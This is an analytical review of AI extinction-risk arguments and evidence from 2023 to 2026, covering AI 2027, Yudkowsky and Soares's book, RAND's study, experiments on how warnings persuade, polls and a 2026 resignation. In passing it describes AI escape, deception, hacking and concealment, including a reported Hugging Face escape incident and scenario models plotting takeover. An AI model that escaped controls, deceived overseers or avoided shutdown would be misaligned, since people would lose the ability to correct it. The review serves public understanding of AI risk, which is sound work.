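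In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the book's argument but thought its story sounded like overly dramatic science fiction. He explained the book's blunt message as a deliberate choice. People who favour gradual reform think caution keeps academics and officials listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one.

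The Lawfare review called the book ambitious and persuasively written but said its thesis was unproven. It identified three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters because people could learn a lot from weaker systems that fail visibly, as long as the failures resemble those of a superintelligence.

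*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several critics. Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises set out the usual argument, asks how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. A system with strange motives might still reliably refuse to seize power, which would be enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate jobs, called the book's claims "unfalsifiable stories of doom". They have a financial interest in the answer, but their objection is serious. If misbehaviour counts as evidence that a model is dangerous, and good behaviour only as a sign that it may be hiding something, no ordinary observation can count against the theory. Tests such as the noise experiment in *AI 2027* might count against it, and the book would have been stronger with more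 of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer many objections on a website rather than in their book. *Resources for Introduction* says that the book covers the entire core argument and that the online pages go further into questions and objections. For example, the book discusses whether machines can become smarter than people, while the online *Resources for Chapter 12* answers the objection that people must accept some risk because nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe.

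The online resources also include a draft treaty. The book itself proposes that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Like the 2023 pause letter, it is more exact about the remedy than about the danger. This is consistent with its claim to know the outcome but not the route, but a government would have to accept severe restrictions on the strength of an argument about training.

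### Whether AI could physically do it

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses a much narrower question, whether an AI system could kill everyone, and leaves aside whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the report with an engineer and a mathematician, and explained their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

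RAND researchers studied three threats. They concluded that a nuclear war using every warhead in the world would be a catastrophe but wouldn't kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They couldn't determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and they couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover, so to cause extinction an AI system would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

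The most worrying result concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but deliberately manufacturing enormous amounts of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. They also noted that several methods combined might succeed where each alone would fail.

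Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people and hide its actions, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. An AI system that killed the workers at its power stations too early would shut itself down, which is why the robots in *AI 2027* matter so much to the plot.

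Vermeer wrote that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and couldn't happen by accident, but also that it was "not absurd" to say AI could cause it. He rejected a shutdown of AI development because people care about its benefits, and recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more AI safety research. These measures would be sensible even if AI posed no risk of extinction. His case against a shutdown is less well supported. On Huw Price's principle, it depends on how much people would give up by stopping, how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely it is, and Vermeer describes what people would give up only in general terms.

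The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, criticized the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that people who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The nonprofit argued that an AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later by any method, so the threshold that matters is taking control.

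The objection is right that RAND tested only for extinction, which leaves out a permanent loss of power that kills few people. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the comparison doesn't explain how an AI system would acquire comparable force. The reply concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation could hardly prove or disprove it. A reader commented underneath that it "could have done with a concrete example". The Observatory also found the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's short commentary on it, and agreed with its focus on what AI systems can do.

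### What story form adds and what it hides

The five questions give different results for the three works.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | RAND study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Fictional models with dates and, for the early ones, amounts of training | Any superintelligence built with methods like today's | Hypothetical AI with four required capabilities |
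| What abilities? | Superhuman coding by March 2027, superintelligence by December 2027 | Better than humanity at nearly all mental work | Control of physical systems, persuasion, concealment and survival without people |
| What steps to harm? | Monthly steps in 2027, then yearly ones to 2030 | A general argument about training, plus the Sable story | Three physical threats, without an account of how the AI got its aim |
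| What evidence? | Measured trends up to 2026, exercises and guesses after that | How models are trained, and analogies with evolution and history | Estimates of what would kill everyone |
| What probability? | Ranges of dates for abilities, none for the whole story | Near certainty, without a calculation | None |

The works are strongest on different steps of the usual argument. Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on why a system would have the wrong aims, while Vermeer's team assumes those aims and studies how the system could cause harm. Only *AI 2027* tries to connect all the steps, and it includes the people who might stop the system.

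In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but that a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario on similar grounds, writing that nobody has a crystal ball but that such work can raise important questions.

The committee's vote in *AI 2027* shows how a story can prompt questions that a probability, such as a 20 per cent chance that safety staff will be ignored, does not. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, so a reader can ask who would sit on such a committee, what evidence they would see and who could overrule them.

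A story can also hide how much it assumes. Suppose a plot has 20 turning points, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going the way the writer describes. If they are independent, the whole plot has only about a 12 per cent chance of happening, though each turn seems likely to the reader. Other plots may lead to the same ending, so the ending itself may be more likely than that. *AI 2027* explored other branches and invited readers to write more, but most readers know only the published ones.

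*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, a 2025 column in The Star, told readers that the scenario was invented, calling it "detailed" and "fictional". Readers who know this may still find the later takeover more credible than they should, because the graphs and simulations lend authority to the whole text but support only the predicted dates when AI gains certain abilities. Sable has less of this problem because it is clearly a story.

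### Eighty-one academic papers

In the same article as their criticism of SB 1047, Bareis and colleagues also reviewed academic papers. They searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries, 45 of them duplicates. They kept 110 papers after checking the abstracts and 81 after reading those papers. At least two of the three scholars read each paper.

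Bareis and colleagues objected to three habits. First, many papers gave probabilities or dates without adequate grounds. They argued that such numbers make a guess look objective, turn its writer into an "expert" and imply that someone must act. Second, many papers treated AI as a lone agent whose abilities keep growing, and a considerable proportion defined dangerous AI through consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Third, almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment, regulation and the power of technology companies. The exceptions included an article by David Thorstad on the physical limits to faster growth, and one that compared runaway AI to a market economy pursuing returns on capital.

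The complaint about numbers applies well to the 2023 survey and partly to *AI 2027*, where a simulation turned uncertain guesses into smooth graphs. The complaint about missing conditions doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which estimates global spending on AI and the electricity it uses, gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and includes smuggled chips, congressional subpoenas and a dispute over who controls the company. The scenario becomes more like the papers towards the end, when governments mostly do what the AI systems advise. Sable fits the description of a lone agent better.

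Bareis and colleagues couldn't have included any of these works, because they searched at least six months before the first one appeared. Their sample is also a poor guide to the field in 2024. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" near "AI", and kept only papers mainly about existential risk. A technical paper on models that cheat their scoring rules would be missing if it never used those phrases. Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* weren't journal articles, and laboratories publish much of their testing on their own websites. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that two databases can't cover every view, but they mention this mainly to explain why so few critics appear in the sample. The sample also leaves out many of the most careful arguments for the risk.

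Some of their descriptions of the field are doubtful too. They write that longtermists value future people above people alive today, but longtermists usually argue that future people matter equally and that there may be a great many of them. They also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill humanity. They report most of their findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion" of papers, so a reader can't tell whether a habit occurs in 30 of the 81 papers or in 70.

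Their central request is still sound despite these problems. They want people who speculate about AI to start from firm premises about the world as it is, including its economic and political limits. *AI 2027* is an attempt to do that, and it is the only one of the three works of 2025 that anyone can check against events.

### The forecasts in December 2026

*AI 2027* was right that agents would improve quickly and become important to programmers, but it underestimated how much AI companies would earn in 2026. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion that year. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so at least one of them was earning at a rate of at least $50 billion a year.

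AI 2027 also placed advanced AI hacking later than it arrived. In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human hackers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a similar reason in April 2026, nine months earlier. But OpenBrain tells only a small circle what its model can do, while Anthropic announced its model publicly.

The scenario overestimated China's computing capacity, at least on the available evidence. In it, China builds a site in mid-2026 with enough power for the world's largest AI cluster. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

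*AI 2027* was too optimistic about misbehaviour. In its late 2025, users no longer see incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and serious deception appears only in rigged demonstrations. Nine months into the timeline, COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* judged that alignment problems were arriving well before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. COAI is an obscure source, but later events support the judgement. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as *Fortune* reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. None of them amounts to a long-term plot like Agent-4's. Problems that appear early, while people can still switch the systems off, also give researchers something to study.

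The scenario's most important forecast is that by March 2027, AI systems can complete coding tasks that would take a skilled person years. In December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Progress would have to accelerate enormously to close that gap in three months, so the later dates in the team's own revisions look more realistic than the one in the title.

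RAND's study and the book contained no dated predictions, so nothing that happened by December 2026 could confirm or refute them. RAND's four requirements can still serve as a checklist. AI systems had become much better at deceiving people and getting into computer systems, but they still depended on people for electricity, repairs and new chips.

The central choice in *AI 2027*, whether to slow down while ahead, came up in reality. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

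## What warnings do to the people who hear them, 2024 to 2026

People publish scenarios, books and one-sentence statements to change what others believe about AI, and starting in 2024 researchers tested whether they succeed. Some critics feared that the warnings were so persuasive that they drew concern away from harms AI was already causing, while some campaigners feared that they had almost no effect.

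### Extinction headlines and present harms

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 put forward the distraction hypothesis without measuring anything. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich then tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The experiments had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

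One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

The catastrophic headlines did make catastrophe seem more plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read them rated AI's ability to cause existential risks 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. The larger difference is 7 per cent of the scale's range, equivalent to 28 readers in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not moving. That is a noticeable effect for five headlines, but far too small to make an unworried person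 start campaigning.

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same readers should have become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. These are the differences from the control group in how they rated such harms:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
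| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only fall was 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, equivalent to 42 readers in 100 dropping by one point. Taken alone, it would be hard to put down to chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three of 69 false hypotheses would pass by luck. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just too high to pass. The third experiment asked more people the same question and found a small rise that could easily be due to chance.

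The article's title is therefore firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed. If headlines about extinction do distract people, the effect is small, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it when they looked again. The clearest result about present harms, the +0.18, points the other way, as if a frightening story about one danger from AI made the others seem more plausible too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found that survey respondents who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also worried more about misinformation. That is only a correlation, and it could arise because some people worry more in general.

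Another result suggests some caution about the ratings. People thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. That is strange if they had human extinction in mind, since extinction would include the loss of every job. They may instead have been reporting a general sense of seriousness.

### Newsrooms, legislatures and budgets

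A person filling in a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an editor with room for one story about AI, or a legislative committee with a single afternoon for hearings, has to choose. Most critics who complained about distraction had these institutions in mind. The experiments also measured opinions right after one short reading, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage.

Policymakers and the public do not seem to have neglected present harms in 2023, the year the extinction statement came out. Biden's executive order, signed five months after the statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as models that might evade control. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and the labelling of AI content. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring.

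Foundations also kept funding work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, about four times as much per year. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but set no timetable.

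The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

This evidence does not settle the question. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect what their staff thought before the warnings. Concern about bias might also have grown faster without the extinction statement, and there is no way to check. But if doomsday talk deprived other work of attention and money, as the strong version of the claim holds, budgets should have shown some sign of it by the end of 2023, and it is hard to find one.

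### What experts knew, and what short readings changed

The usual argument for an AI catastrophe depends on instrumental convergence, an idea many specialists had barely come across. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, graduate students and engineers, and 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as just 21 per cent, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

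Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that subject, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

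Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and suggests that experts mostly meet cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*. The survey fits this explanation and others. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know these terms and worry about the risks, and they could account for much of the link between the two. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

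People can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents couldn't have explained instrumental convergence, yet 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Although 77 per cent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent said that such risks were overstated, so at least one in five held both views.

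Field could test the explanation a little, because each survey respondent read one of four texts chosen at random. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell on why aligning AI is hard, Bill Joy's older piece about dangerous technologies, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that vividly describes rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, a *Wired* article on preventing misuse, mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and it rose about as much after the *Wired* article as after the warnings.

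Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. One complained about a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that the same reading relied on extending a line on a graph, a complaint people also made about *AI 2027*.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large change. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The result is weak evidence that arguments fail, and somewhat better evidence that five minutes of argument doesn't change a specialist's opinion much.

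A pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, seems to point the other way. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned. But Wilson asked people whether their views had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the expected answer. Field asked for the same ratings before and after, which makes the expected answer harder to guess.

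AI experts are on average less worried about AI than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate a selection from 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. Together with Field's survey, this suggests that concern tends to be lower among people who know how to build AI systems and higher among those who know the literature on how these systems might fail.

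### Eight weeks of argument

A longer exchange might have more effect than short readings. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried one in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

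The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing on an online forum and talking in pairs on moderated video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition, because an AI system that ruled over billions of people forever would not count.

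| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously after GPT-4. For these three, the warnings seem to have worked as intended, by persuading them that others would act.

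Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement. In a final survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have. The sceptics knew the case about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. The concerned participants knew the objections that killing everyone is very hard and that a long chain of steps would have to go wrong. Many experts in Field's survey lacked such concepts and were less worried, but the participants here understood the concepts and arguments and still gave probabilities that differed by a factor of more than 150.

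Both sides put the chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90 per cent. They differed on how common dangerous goals would be in AI systems, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and above all how quickly these changes would happen. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. When the question covered a thousand years and a broader set of disasters, the median estimate was 40 per cent among the concerned and 30 per cent among sceptics.

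Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, the testing organisation, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In an example from the project, a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and the chance of a certain event at one in five. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 per cent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 1 per cent, as consistent forecasts require.

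The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It mattered because sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. This difference is relevant to anyone writing a warning, because evidence that would move one side often wouldn't move the other.

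Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute, rarely end in conversion in other fields either. In the survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said no one's had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. The forecasters were also hard to persuade because the organisers had picked people at the two extremes.

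Agreement on the probability of catastrophe may matter less than it seems. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. This is nearly Huw Price's argument about the low bar, though it comes from the side that the warnings had supposedly failed to persuade.

### An evening at Harvard

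On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised its argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing may understand human goals better than earlier systems would have. The audience then asked questions.

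*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the estimates that audience members gave before and after the event. The main question repeated the wording of the 2023 survey of AI researchers on extinction or severe disempowerment, but added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

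| How much people had heard of the argument before | Number | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People chose from bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so the changes look coarser than real shifts in opinion. Nine of the 15 near-newcomers moved up, and if each moved one 20-point band, the group's average change would be exactly 12 points. The expert row covers only two people, too few to show that the talk made experts more doubtful.

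The pattern is what you would expect if arguments mainly persuade people who haven't heard them before, and it fits the forecasters' experience, but it also fits other explanations. Kestin and Soares didn't survey a comparison group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on a different subject. They therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of sitting in a hall where a persuasive speaker has just said that everyone will die. They acknowledge this pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. They also waited until after the event to ask how much people had already heard, and someone whose mind had just changed might remember having known less than they did.

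The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of researchers. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 per cent before the talk to 96 per cent afterwards. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

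Unlike in Field's survey, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than newcomers at the start of the evening, and by the end they were somewhat less worried. The two studies measured different kinds of familiarity in different kinds of people, but together they give little support to the idea that people simply become less sceptical as they learn more.

### Campaigning on jobs and children

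People who want strict rules for AI may not need the public to believe that AI could cause human extinction. In 2025 some campaigners argued that they should mostly stop trying to persuade people of it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that the existential risk is real but think warnings about it put most people off. They recommend that campaigns concentrate on jobs, children and relationships.

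They give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. And people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, but they have never experienced an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* make the danger easier to picture but, in their view, also lead people to associate it with killer robots and superheroes.

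Their main evidence is a test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. To find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, the test gave each person 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last.

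Google searches for "AI extinction" jumped when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 but stayed rare, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old in California whose parents blamed ChatGPT.

The message test supports a narrower claim than the one drawn from it. Respondents chose the best and worst of four messages, which shows how the themes rank but not how persuasive each one is. If five themes each persuaded 40 per cent of people and a sixth persuaded 30 per cent, the sixth would come last and still be worth using. Each theme also had only three sentences, so a single message about AI as a therapist, written as a little story, pulled down the average for mental health. None of the messages was long enough to explain a mechanism, so the test compares slogans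 and gives little evidence about explanations.

According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological explanations apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy even though it was about mass death. They reply that people then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, AI warnings are hampered more by the lack of a precedent than by the mention of death,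 and might work better after an accident that people could picture.

The larger difficulty is that concern about jobs and children may not lead to action on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by present harms would include safety tests, independent audits and liability, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They concede that campaigns might instead end with age limits for chatbots, which do nothing about a model that deceives its developer. California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk in 2025 without a mass movement about extinction, though both were weaker than the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

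Their advice also fits poorly with the experiments on headlines. If warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, campaigners can talk about both. A campaign that cites jobs when its organisers are mainly worried about extinction risks losing its reputation for honesty when someone notices.

### An incident instead of an authority

Engagious' short report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups from the summer of 2026, which tested what happens when a catastrophic warning is paired with a real event. Engagious, a consultancy, was looking for effective arguments for AI safety rules. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show their reactions as they hear a message.

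In July, participants heard that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face hosts AI models for developers, and according to the script, an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

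This is close to what the sceptical forecasters had said would change their minds. It also differs from the extinction statement, whose main support was the standing of its signatories. Several of the five questions can be answered for this incident, because it involves a particular system with demonstrated abilities and a record of what it did. The incident doesn't include the remaining steps from a break-in to a catastrophe, which the August listeners apparently filled in themselves.

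In the August groups, some people brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious had encouraged this with a new script that admitted AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Even so, the responses suggest that technical detail and familiar stories need not compete for an audience's belief. A documented event seems to have made the old stories more credible, whereas an appeal to authority had not moved conservatives.

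The evidence is weak because the groups were small, the July and August participants were different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an argument that AI makes people stupid. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either the incident or the executives, with everything else the same.

People in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies, including a kill switch, compulsory incident reports and government tests, whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe.

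### Public concern in September 2026

By September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about the largest risks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

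These figures measure different things. Someone can be concerned about an outcome they think improbable, and "moderate risk" might mean 30 per cent to one person and 1 per cent to another. The 17 per cent who think destruction almost certain can't all be acting on that belief, or they would talk about little else. Asking people directly about AI also reminds them of it. When Trippenbach's team surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment when they listed important problems.

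Worry about AI ending humanity has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures in September 2026 at 61 and 44 per cent. Both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings from letters, laboratory tests and books, so warnings alone don't explain the change among liberals. They may have been reacting partly to the Trump administration's closeness to the industry.

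Most people also worry more about humans misusing AI than about an AI system acting by itself. The Quinnipiac poll showed this pattern, as did a survey of 2,051 adults that month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), although most of its respondents also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. The runaway machine is the more famous story, but criminal misuse of AI involves fewer unfamiliar steps.

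People reject the warnings for more than one reason. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed and explained why, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them expected it to do other harm. Many thought other threats were more urgent. Only 8.8 per cent said that people would keep AI under control, although most of the technical argument is about this point.

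The polls show wide support for rules and much less for stopping AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause in development, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and the rest didn't know. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it. People in the July focus groups backed safety rules even when they did not expect a catastrophe, so the 86 per cent can't be counted as people persuaded by the extinction warnings.

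## The resignation warning of September 2026 and the demand for specifics

In the same month as those polls, a man who resigned from Anthropic said that AI could kill everyone. His resignation led television interviewers, newspaper columnists and presidents to discuss human extinction, and reporters spent the next few weeks asking him and others how AI could cause it.

### A resignation and an estimate

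On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". NDTV's headline, *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, comes from his next claim, that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

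Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues whose beliefs Coxon had described, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which means finding ways to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning one. Several news accounts repeated the 10 per cent figure without these qualifications.

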